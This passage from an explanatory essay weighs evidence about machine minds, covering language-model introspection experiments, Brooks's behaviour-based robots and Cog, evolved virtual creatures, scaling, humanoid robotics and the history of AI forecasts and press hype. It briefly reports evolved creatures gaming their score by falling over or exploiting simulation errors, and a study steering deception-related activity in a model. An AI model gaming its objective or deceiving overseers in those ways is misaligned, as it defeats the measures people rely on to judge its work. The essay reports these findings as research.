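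But a known mechanism doesn't always count against a mind. Turing complained that if you describe how a machine could do something, critics decide that the method is "really rather base". By that standard, a complete diagram of the human brain would prove that nobody has a mind. Whether a mechanism is evidence for or against a mind depends on what it does. Suppose a robot stores a description of its own body, compares it with the image in a mirror, and uses the difference to find a mark that nobody trained it to look for. Knowing how this works would be a good reason to say that the robot recognises itself. It wouldn't show whether recognising itself feels like anything to the robot, and people who agree about the mechanism can still disagree about that.

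### Language models

Language models, the trained networks behind chatbots, have made the argument about easy contrivances pressing again, because they can discuss sonnets at least as well as Turing's imaginary machine. In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a version of Turing's imitation game in which participants spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a model. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular sort of young person, and 36 per cent when it wasn't. These instructions had much the same role as Jefferson's good demonstrator. Gonçalves thinks that Turing's rules exclude any machine specially prepared for the game, which would rule out GPT-4.5 with these instructions.

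Public opinion depends heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey that Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues published in 2025, about one American adult in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient. In a study published in 2024, two-thirds of 300 Americans thought it at least somewhat possible that ChatGPT had experiences, and those who used it more rated the possibility higher. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among AI researchers. People also saw intentions in Heider and Simmel's moving triangles, so these opinions are not much of a guide to what the models are like.

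The models' own statements, taken at face value, are not much better evidence. Developers train them on a great deal of writing by people who describe their feelings, so a model could produce convincing descriptions whether or not it had feelings itself. Models are more like the pigeons than the chimpanzees in that developers also train them in how to talk about themselves, so a denial of feelings is as unreliable as a claim to have them.

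In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic addressed part of this problem. He recorded the pattern of activity inside a model associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. It often reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own words.

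Injecting a concept is rather like applying Gallup's dye. In both cases the experimenter puts a mark where the subject has no ordinary way of finding it, then compares the results with and without the mark. Lindsey's result is good evidence that some of the model's reports depend on its internal state. But the model failed to detect the concept four times out of five, and Lindsey did not claim that it was conscious. A machine can monitor itself without feeling anything, as a car does when it turns on its oil light.

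Also in 2025, Cameron Berg and colleagues altered activity associated with deception in a model. Claims of having experiences appeared more often in its output when they reduced this activity, and less often when they increased it. They suggested that the usual denials of experience might be a kind of role-play. That is possible, but the same activity may also affect how closely a model's output follows the answers its developers trained it to give, whether or not those answers are true.

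Another approach is to examine how a machine works. In a 2023 report, which they developed into a journal article in 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. According to one theory, the brain has a workspace of limited capacity that makes selected information available to all its specialised parts. Researchers can check whether a machine has anything similar without relying on its descriptions of itself. The layers of a language model do share a common channel, but Butlin, Long and colleagues doubted in 2023 that it is limited in the way the theory requires. Researchers are harder to fool when they use this method than when they rely on conversation, although the method depends on theories that scientists developed for human brains and still dispute.

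In January 2026 the research group Rethink Priorities combined evidence about behaviour and internal structure under several rival views of consciousness. It concluded that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively, and was much stronger against ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' sentences into questions. The weights in the calculation come from expert judgement, so the ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than any particular probability.

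People who share Jefferson's doubts would be most persuaded by a model that described its own experience without having learned to from people. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed keeping everything about consciousness out of a machine's training and then testing whether it grasps ideas such as a mind leaving its body. This would be very difficult with a language model, because so much human writing mentions feelings. A more practical test would be whether reports like those in Lindsey's experiment become reliable and extend to states that nobody trained the model to describe. If models' reports of feelings stay the same however much experimenters change the models' internal activity, anyone inclined to believe those reports should become more doubtful.

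None of this would persuade someone who agrees with Jonas. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and better conversation would not make a model alive. A machine that had to keep rebuilding itself to survive would meet more of Seth's conditions, even if it could not talk. Evidence against his view would have to come from living brains, for instance if scientists replaced some of a patient's nerve cells with electronic ones and the patient's experience stayed the same.

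## Whether simple mechanisms can be built up into minds

The builders of a simple machine may be right about what it will lead to even if observers misjudge what it is. Brooks expected to reach human intelligence eventually by extending the methods behind his insect-like robots. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar progression. He compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates and thought that a thousand times more computing power should make reptile-like machines possible.

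Hubert Dreyfus compared the early successes of symbolic AI to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. The same doubt applies to a robot insect. It is a first step towards a mind only if the method that gets it round a room can be extended to tasks such as following a recipe or planning a journey.

### Kirsh and the tea tray

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, challenged the claim, which he attributed to Brooks, that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. He used "concept" to mean the ability to pick out something that several objects have in common and combine it with other ideas. A creature with the concept of red can think about a red apple when no apple is in sight.

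Kirsh conceded that a robot can manage without a plan when its surroundings determine each move. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, needs a sharp eye but hardly any foresight, because a piece either fits or doesn't, and a correct piece never spoils a later move.

To make tea for guests, a host has to know how many people are in the next room, put out enough cups, and leave space on the tray for things that are still in the cupboard. Kirsh accepted that insect-like control could handle the pouring and stirring, but not the rest. He gave other examples of tasks that depend on more than a creature can sense at the time, such as predicting what people will do, taking advice, and working out how much paper will wrap a parcel.

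He saw similar problems with desires and learning. A robot that opens the fridge and acts on its strongest desire will eat sludge for breakfast, even if it could have a voucher for a five-course lunch instead. A robot hand that finds drink cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny circle will be no use with a coffee cup, although the two objects are similar if you think of them as containers.

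These examples show convincingly that a household robot needs information its sensors are not supplying, but they are weaker evidence about how the robot must store it. At several points Kirsh argues only that it is hard to see how a robot could cope without concepts, and he finished revising the paper in January 1988, when there were few robots to learn from. Matarić's Toto later stored a map of an office without any statements about the office. But Kirsh had allowed for something like this, since he accepted that a machine might have concepts without identifiable symbols.

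Kirsh answered that the 97 per cent figure depends on how you count abilities. In his example, he drives home mostly on autopilot, but at one junction he has to choose between the highway and another road. That choice takes up a tiny part of the journey but determines all the turns that follow.

Brooks replied in a 1997 paper, "From Earwigs to Humans". He admitted that behaviour-based robots had mostly imitated how insects walk and navigate, and had done very little with objects. He still thought scaling up from insects would lead to an account of human intelligence quite unlike that of traditional AI. His main support was a robot his group was still building.

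### Cog

The robot was Cog, a humanoid with a head, torso and arms but no legs. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) proposed it both as a general-purpose robot and as a way to study human thought. They drew on a theory that abstract ideas develop from bodily experience, which would explain why people talk of "confronting" a fact or "viewing" a problem. If the theory is right, a robot needs a humanlike body to think like a person.

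The plan covered the four years from September 1993 to September 1997. The team's later reports show how far it got:

| In the plan | What Cog did |
|---|---|
| follow moving objects and shift its gaze quickly | did both |
| reach for things | taught itself to point at what it saw, and later poked objects to find their edges |
| recognise faces | found faces and eyes, and learned to recognise faces |
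| mimic people's movements | copied nods and shakes of the head |
| simple language | at most a few names for things |
| mental rehearsal, imagination | neither |

Cog's arms could also turn a crank and saw wood. These were respectable results in robotics, but the project never combined them all in one creature, a failing Brooks had criticized in other people's AI research. Brooks and Stein had warned that some of Cog's parts would be incompatible experiments because several students would be working at once.

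The team's ambitions shrank. In MIT News (1994), Brooks said he would know they had succeeded "when the graduate students feel bad about switching off the robot". That is a poor test of a mind, since people also hesitate to switch off much simpler robots. By March 1998 he admitted, in MIT News' *Team building humanoid robot*, that a machine like the android Commander Data in *Star Trek* probably would not arrive in his lifetime. *Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, presented humanoid robots as tools for exploring theories of human intelligence. By 2005 work on Cog had stopped, and Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* gave Brooks's goals as the dexterity of a six-year-old and a toddler's ability to recognise objects.

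In the journal *Nature* in 2001, Brooks asked why neither robots nor simulated creatures seemed properly alive. He suggested that researchers might have a few settings wrong, that their models might be too simple, or that their computers might be too slow. The explanation he favoured was that everyone was missing some basic idea about living things.

Slow computers were certainly part of the problem. The first version of Cog's brain could have up to 256 processors running at 16 million cycles a second, or

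256 × 16 million ≈ 4.1 billion cycles a second,

which is about what one fast core in a modern phone manages. Cog is therefore weak evidence that the approach could never work. It is better evidence that adding behaviours by hand does not get easier as a robot grows, because the team had to design each new ability and then make it cooperate with the others.

### Letting evolution do the design

Some researchers hoped to avoid designing the parts. In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked with computer graphics, evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated world. A set of instructions determined each creature's body and the network that moved it. Sims tested about 300 creatures at a time on a task such as swimming, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with altered or combined copies of the survivors. After 50 to 100 generations, which took a few hours on a 32-processor machine, some creatures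 paddled, some wriggled like snakes, and some steered towards a light.

Braitenberg had imagined a similar procedure for his Vehicle 6, and Sims confirmed that it could produce designs nobody fully understood. But it favored high scores however the creatures achieved them. A tall creature could gain speed by falling over, so Sims had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed. He also warned that creatures would evolve to exploit any error in the simulated physics.

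At the University of Sussex, Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff avoided that problem by using a real camera, which hung from a frame and moved about like a small robot. It had to approach a white triangle and ignore a rectangle. Artificial evolution determined both the network's connections and which patches of the camera's picture it used. One successful controller needed only two patches. As the camera turned, the triangle's sloping side reached one patch before the other, while the rectangle's upright side reached both at almost the same time.

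The solution was elegant, but the controller had nothing like a concept of a triangle and would presumably have approached a leaning plank too. Real-world tests are also slow. If each of 30 controllers gets four one-minute trials, a generation takes two hours and a hundred generations take more than eight days.

Faster computers improved evolved virtual creatures less than one might expect. Dan Lessin and colleagues observed in 2013, 19 years after Sims's work, that the creatures' behaviour had not become clearly more complex than following a light, which Walter's tortoises had done in 1949.

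### What did scale

An evolutionary trial produces very little information. The score shows how far a creature swam, but not which connection to change. Ashby's homeostat had the same weakness, which made its search impractically slow. The perceptron's learning rule gave the direction in which to adjust each weight, but it only worked for a single layer.

Backpropagation, the method behind the 1986 network that learned exclusive-or, extends this to many layers. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, giving an output of 6 when the right answer is 5. Lowering the first weight by 0.1 would lower the output by 0.3, while lowering the second by 0.1 would lower it by 0.2. Backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate the effect of every weight. In a network with a billion weights, changing one weight at a time would take a billion runs, while backpropagation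 finds all the effects with about as much computation as three runs.

The method needed far more examples and computing power than anyone had in 1986. Rosenblatt's perceptron had at most a few thousand adjustable weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, and its training text would take a person about 1,700 years to read without a break. In the same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error fell steadily as the model grew, provided it had enough data and training. With ten times as many weights, the error was

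10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84

times as large, a fall of 16 per cent. Adding units to a homeostat had made it harder to settle, whereas adding weights to one of these networks made it predict better.

Each unit in such a network still does little more than multiply, add and apply a simple rule to the result. In that sense, simple mechanisms can be built up into very capable systems. The designers chose an overall structure and a task, usually predicting the next piece of text, and training adjusted all the weights together. Nobody built these networks by perfecting an insect-like robot and then adding layers to it.

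### What this does to the old positions

Walter was right that connections matter more than the parts they join, but his count of possible wirings didn't matter, because the difficulty was finding a useful one. Ashby was right to want a machine that set its own connections, but wrong to have it search without anything to guide it. Braitenberg had hoped to reach minds by adding parts that his readers could understand, but a trained network is very hard to understand as a whole, even though each of its parts is easy to understand.

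Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires a symbol system looks weaker than it did in 1975, since nobody gave language models the kind of rules for manipulating symbols that Newell and Simon described. A defender could reply that the models write out their reasoning in words and formulas, and that training may have produced a symbol system inside them. That reply may be right, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to refute.

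Kirsh's view has held up better than that of either side in his dispute. Language models can follow advice, make plans and explain what a can has in common with a cup. These tasks seem to need concepts, as Kirsh said, but designers did not have to supply them. Researchers can also find patterns of activity inside these models that correspond to concepts, as Lindsey did with text in capital letters.

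AI's results in mathematics count most against the view that intelligence needs a body. In November 2026 people using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That month OpenAI also released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The conjecture was that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, an object no creature has ever physically handled. *Intelligence without Robots* argued that AI research does not need robots, and that argument has held up well.

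Brooks has accepted part of this. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he wrote that language models had become fluent without any of the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need. He found this "head spinning".

The models do get their grounding from people, who had bodies when they wrote the training text, and this may explain why a model's descriptions of weight or pain make sense. But it only supports the claim that somebody needed a body at some point. Brooks and Stein had built Cog on the stronger idea that a machine must have bodily experience of its own to think as people do.

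Brooks's old claim that perception is harder than reasoning has fared better. "Humanity's First Exam" (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. That share partly reflects the test's design, which started from questions that some model had already got wrong. It does not mean that the models see badly in general, since a model scoring 97 per cent gets only about 16 questions wrong. Still, it is striking that systems able to settle open problems in geometry made most of their errors in visual perception.

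### Robots that learn from people

Large trained networks now control robots too. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson describing a common method, in which a person steers a robot by remote control through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds and repeats it hundreds of times. A network then learns to imitate the recordings. This works for jobs that earlier programmers failed to automate, such as folding towels, which can crumple in endless ways. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes.

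Some companies want to train robots on video of people instead, because there could be far more of it. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, argues that a humanoid sees and moves so much like a person that it can learn directly from everyday video. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do ordinary tasks.

Brooks thinks these companies are collecting the wrong data, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

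The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but the woman in it had learned to use her hands with a sense of touch. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that a machine might learn the same task from other signals. Another reader mentioned a different woman, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that companies are promising robots that can replace people in those jobs.

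A third reader raised a more awkward objection. Sceptics used to say that language models could never master language because text leaves out the things words refer to. They were wrong, so the reader asked why video should not be enough for learning manual skills.

I think the comparison only partly holds. A language model learns from text and produces text, but a robot hand that learns from video has to produce forces, which video mostly does not record. A hand holding a cup looks nearly the same whether it is squeezing gently or twice as hard, unless the cup slips or cracks. A network could learn something from the slips and cracks, but it would need a great many of them. The reader who raised the objection also noted that no collection of dexterity data is comparable in size to the internet.

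Brooks also worries about safety. A walking humanoid keeps its balance by driving its motors hard, and its legs can lash out if it falls. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, and he calculates that its motors need at least eight times the energy. The energy of a fall goes up sixteen times, because the heavier robot also falls twice as far. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid.

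### Brooks's forecasts and the builders' replies

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed at which a technology spreads. New ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, he says, and reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. His forecasts for robots and AI, most of which date from 2018, are correspondingly slow:

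| Development | Brooks's forecast |
|---|---|
| dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest, and by 2040, he hopes |
| a robot that can get around almost any American home | an expensive product in 2030 at the earliest, an affordable one in 2035 |
| a robot that helps old people wash, get out of bed and so on | 2028 at the earliest, and in reality much later |
| AI with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 at the earliest |
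| a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | 2048 at the earliest |
| a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | not before 2050 |

In 2025 he added that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. When he reviewed the older forecasts in mid-2026, he wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could handle the stairs and clutter of ordinary homes, and that the homes in companies' videos were more like film sets.

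Most of these forecasts give only an earliest date, so they are wrong only if the event happens before then. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investors. But few people have more experience of selling robots. One company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and another sold thousands of humanoids without legs to factories and laboratories. Fortune (2025) reported that he called Elon Musk's vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

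Some of Brooks's criticisms are too sweeping. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoid companies' robots had demonstrated no practical work and could not recharge themselves. But two months earlier Figure had reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. This is useful work, though it is one task in a place that hardly changes. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech had also shown a humanoid changing its own battery.

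Some people who build humanoid robots share some of Brooks's doubts about them. He quotes several from a *Wall Street Journal* story of December 2025. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics said the company was still trying to make a humanoid that does useful work, and Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

A commenter apparently from Agility told Brooks that companies can separate humanoids from workers, as they already do with other industrial robots, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks replied that all future timelines are conservative until they turn out not to be.

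Brooks says he reaches into a pocket of his bag all the time without being able to see inside, feels several objects and pulls out the one he wants. This task would be a good test of the dispute about touch. If a robot trained only on video could do it reliably in bags it had not encountered before, Brooks would be wrong about the data. If only robots with good artificial skin learned it, Figure and Tesla would have reason to change their plans.

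## What people came to expect, and how the forecasts fared

Brooks puts dates on his forecasts so that people can check them. Most people who wrote about the tortoises or the perceptron gave no dates, but their stories may still have led readers to expect thinking machines too soon. Researchers might have been less easily impressed because they knew how the machines worked, so their forecasts should be considered separately.

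### Tortoises in Christmas stockings

In December 1949 one newspaper reported that toys which could "feed themselves, sleep, think, walk" might be in children's Christmas stockings in 1950. According to the story, which Holland reprints, Walter's toys could climb stairs, stroll round the garden, recharge their batteries from the light in the room and give an electric shock if someone disturbed them at the wrong moment. The real tortoises ran on three wheels and treated a steep slope as an obstacle, as they did a chair leg. Their photocells passed far too little current to charge a battery.

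The reporter attributed most of this to Walter, who may have been joking or describing plans. Other coverage was better. Holland finds Chapman Pincher's article in the *Daily Express* technically accurate. The BBC's commentary was roughly right about how the tortoises responded to light and touch, although the film was misleading. The BBC also reported Walter's opinion that with more cells the machines "would be able to do many more tricks", a forecast with no date.

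TIME's *Paradise Lost* described Elmer and Elsie as "happy beasties" that looked for dim light to bask in and bright light when they needed food. Walter intended only that a low battery would weaken the amplifier, so that bright light would stop repelling the machine. The circuit contained no separate desires for basking and food.

The press treated the homeostat similarly. In December 1948 the *Daily Herald* ran the headline "The clicking brain is cleverer than man's", and the next month *Time* called the machine the nearest thing to a synthetic brain anyone had designed. It consisted of four magnets that could settle after a disturbance, and it lost each solution when it found another. But Ashby had encouraged such stories with a recent article in *Electronic Engineering*, in which he speculated that a later machine might deal with problems too complex for any human mind.

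The boldest claims were about the perceptron. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The claim came from the Navy and Rosenblatt, who had presented the machine to the press themselves. By then a simulated perceptron had learned to tell marks on the left of a card from marks on the right. The story also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly. Trained networks now do both, but this took more than fifty years.

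Some later coverage was much more restrained. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long *Fortune* article, Burck (1964) wrote only that the perceptron had shown for years that it could get better at recognising numbers and letters.

### The thirty-ton brain

Newspapers had been writing about electronic brains since February 1946, when the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer in Philadelphia. ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second and calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to reach its target. In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from the following months. One Philadelphia newspaper claimed in a headline that the machine "Thinks Faster than Einstein".

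The people who built and used these computers tried to correct the impression. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told a schoolchild that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra, and that bigger machines would make trained mathematicians more necessary. The British physicist Douglas Hartree complained to the London *Times* about its headline "An Electronic Brain". The paper printed his letter, but the phrase stayed in use. A British government department had just announced plans for a "New Automatic Brain", so journalists were not solely responsible.

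Martin concludes that there "can be little doubt" that the ENIAC press conference changed how the public saw computers. This seems right about the vocabulary, but the evidence for a lasting effect on beliefs is weaker. Martin worked mostly from headlines in papers collected for a lawsuit and assumed they were representative. The headlines are evidence of what people could have read, but not of what they believed afterwards. Martin also cites earlier research by Joseph Klapper, who regarded the press as a contributing but not primary cause of public attitudes.

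For a time, the image of the computer as a brain became a commercial problem. According to Penn State, the historian Charles Yood found cartoons in which bosses told staff to stop thinking because the firm had an electronic brain for that. Yood suggests the metaphor helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious about their jobs. The business-machine industry responded with a publicity campaign, and its representatives testified to Congress that electronic brains would not destroy jobs.

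### Three thousand interviews

The best early evidence about public belief is a 1963 survey of Americans that Robert S. Lee of IBM analysed. Datamation's December 1966 issue, *the social implications of information processing*, carried his article, reported 3,000 personal interviews, and summarised the result as public unease over the computer's "purported ability to think".

Interviewers read out statements about computers, and people said whether they agreed. Lee then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that the same people tend to accept or reject together. Noble and O'Connor explain in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* that he found two independent sets of beliefs. Lee called one the "beneficial tool" view, which treated the computer as an instrument of human purposes, and the other the "awesome thinking machine" view, which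 treated it as something that acted more or less on its own.

People who considered computers useful were about as likely as anyone else to think computers could outsmart people. Someone could be glad that a computer was guiding a spacecraft and still find it uncanny. So a newspaper that praised computers did not necessarily make its readers less uneasy.

One flaw in the survey is that its statements included "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening", so anyone who had never thought of a computer as a brain heard the interviewer call it one. The survey also covered computers in general, so it can't show whether anyone's ideas came from a tortoise or a perceptron.

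Martin's earlier article, *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), combined surveys with an analysis of newspapers to examine the wider evidence. In the 1995 paper she wrote that surveys in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 all found a significant number of people who still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. She did not give the percentages there, so it is hard to tell how quickly the belief was fading.

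The survey that Martin dates to 1981 was Perry Morrison's Australian survey, published in 1983. Noble and O'Connor quote his conclusion that his results differed from Lee's. Among his students, the largest factor combined fears of losing jobs, being dehumanised, and depending on unreliable machines that had power over people. But a factor's size depends on how much people differ, not on how many agree. If everyone in the sample had believed that computers think, that belief would not have appeared as a factor. Lee and Morrison could both be right, since many people may still have believed in thinking machines while disagreeing more strongly about jobs.

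Noble and O'Connor put some of Lee's statements to users of a computerised library catalogue at the same Australian university in 1984. They kept 271 sets of answers after discarding about a third as incomplete or careless. Low scores meant agreement:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| computers are very important to the space programme | 1.8 |
| they are so amazing that they stagger your imagination | 4.0 |
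| there is no limit to what they can do | 5.4 |
| they have their own minds, which the user cannot alter | 5.7 |
| they can make important decisions better than people | 5.8 |

Most of these people apparently did not see the computer as a mind, though students who chose to answer questions at a computer terminal are hardly typical of the public. Almost 96 per cent approved of the catalogue, including many who distrusted computers in general. People's opinions of a machine they use may be a poor guide to what they expect of machines they have only read about.

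### What scientists told other scientists

Martin's 1993 article put most of the blame on journalists and described computer scientists as trying to restrain them. Natale and Ballatore dispute this in *Imagining the thinking machine*. They studied *Scientific American* and the British *New Scientist*, where researchers often wrote for readers in other fields. They found 1,240 articles through *Scientific American*'s index and about 600 in *New Scientist* between 1956 and 1975, then read about 100 from each closely.

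They identified three recurring patterns. The first was describing machines in words normally used for living things. In 1950, Walter suggested in *Scientific American* that computer engineers had copied their own brains without realising it. In 1971, *New Scientist* headlined a report on a robot with a sense of touch "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling".

The magazines also often responded to present shortcomings by predicting future success. An article in 1960 suggested that AI might help to cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be described as an error in a feedback system. But some of their forecasts were good. In 1964 the road engineer William Glanville predicted that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of British cities. By 1984 computers were controlling networks of traffic lights in London and Glasgow.

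Natale and Ballatore also found that the idea of a thinking machine had critics from early on. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in *Scientific American* that a machine as complex as the brain, built from vacuum tubes, would fill a skyscraper and need all of Niagara's power to run it and all its water to cool it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such disputes helped the idea persist by drawing attention to it, much as arguments with sceptics sustain parapsychology.

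The study makes a convincing case that researchers helped to create the publicity. Its argument that critics made the idea more popular is more speculative. Critics and enthusiasts appeared in the same magazines, but showing that the critics had this effect would require comparing AI with a technology that nobody argued about. Natale and Ballatore acknowledge that they don't know exactly who read the magazines. They also deliberately set aside whether the forecasts were true, so their work can't show whether the researchers expected too much.

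### Forecasts with dates

Some researchers' forecasts were specific enough to check:

| Who, and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | after five minutes of the imitation game, an average interrogator will be right no more than 70 per cent of the time | about 2000 | a language model managed this in a 2025 study |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | a computer will be world chess champion | about 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
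| Simon and Newell, 1958 | a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | about 1968 | arguably 1996, more clearly 2026 |
| Samuel, 1964 | businessmen may discuss tasks with computers almost as they do with staff | about 1984 | possible in the 2020s |
| Wiener, 1964 | computers will use memories made of substances related to genes | about 1974 | still experimental |
| Good, 1965 | more probably than not, someone will build a machine that far surpasses every human intellectually | 2000 | did not happen |
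| Minsky, 1967 | few areas of intellect will remain beyond machines | within a generation | did not happen by the 1990s |

Turing was about 25 years out on the imitation game. He also expected a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to be enough. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 digits each, take up

175 × 10^9 × 16 = 2.8 × 10^12 digits,

or 2,800 times Turing's figure. He was much more cautious in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. When the mathematician Max Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing said at least 100 years. By that estimate the machines were early. A critic who quotes only the 1950 paper makes Turing look more consistently optimistic than he was.

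Simon first presented his and Newell's four forecasts in a talk in November 1957. Besides chess and the theorem, they predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. They did not specify which critics or how many, so it is hard to say when, or whether, the music prediction came true. Psychologists came to use many computer models, but most of their theories are not programs.

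Whether the forecast about a theorem came true is also a matter of judgement. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about sixty years, but people had posed the problem and not everyone would call it important. The AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2026 is a clearer case because Huiberts counts that question among the two big open problems in optimization, though people had posed it too. Simon and Newell were plainly wrong about the date for chess, which took forty years instead of ten. Simon stood by all four forecasts when Burck interviewed him with three years to go, although no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice.

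Good said only that the outcome he forecast was "more probable than not", so one wrong forecast is weak evidence that his judgement was poor. If he thought the chance was 55 per cent, he accepted a 45 per cent chance of being wrong.

Minsky told Burck that a computer might be able to hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, in five if researchers worked hard, and perhaps never if they loafed, so no result could have proved him wrong. He also predicted that within thirty years computers would be smarter than people "in many ways", though they were arguably already better at arithmetic.

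Minsky may not have made the forecast that critics most often hold against him. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky later denied saying this, and Darrach was an unreliable witness, since he also greatly exaggerated what Shakey could do. But Darrach reported that other researchers found the timetable too hopeful and suggested 15 years, so the field would not look very cautious even if he misquoted Minsky.

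In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener had a hunch that substances like those in genes would come into technical use for memory "within the next decade or so" because they store so much in so little space. Researchers have since stored books in DNA, but computers do not use it as memory. The interviewer was more interested in whether robots would take over. Asked if machines might learn more than people, Wiener said "certainly not for a long time, if ever". He blamed any future trouble on people who left everything to the machine, so his most famous worry was compatible with quite modest expectations of machines.

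### Were the experts all so optimistic?

Most of the forecasts in the table come from people who became famous partly for making them. Burck found that people in the field disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do and even about what they had already done. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT compared themselves to pioneers on the edge of a new continent who had tested their "axes on twigs". They said they could in principle cut down any tree, but some might be several miles thick.

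Samuel thought the chance of building a good copy of the brain was about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported this with other people's estimate that the parts would cost over a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents for each nerve cell and 1 cent for each connection. The arithmetic is wrong. With Burck's figure of 10 billion cells, and even if every cell had 10,000 connections, the cost would be

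10^10 × $0.05 + 10^10 × 10,000 × $0.01 ≈ $1 trillion,

which is a million times less. A trillion dollars was still more than the United States produced in a year, so the conclusion holds, but sceptics could be as careless with numbers as enthusiasts.

Michie conducted a more systematic poll in 1972 and published it in *Nature* the following year. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. They could choose 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, or more than 50. Hardly anyone chose 5 or 10, and the rest divided roughly equally among the other three answers. The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Minsky had supposedly predicted three to eight years around this time, but almost none of his colleagues agreed. Michie also asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs.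 About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the forecast, whether they dated from the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

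This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a date with great confidence. It is a weaker measure of what experts believed, because someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to publish a forecast. Michie asked people who might not have published one, and got later dates.

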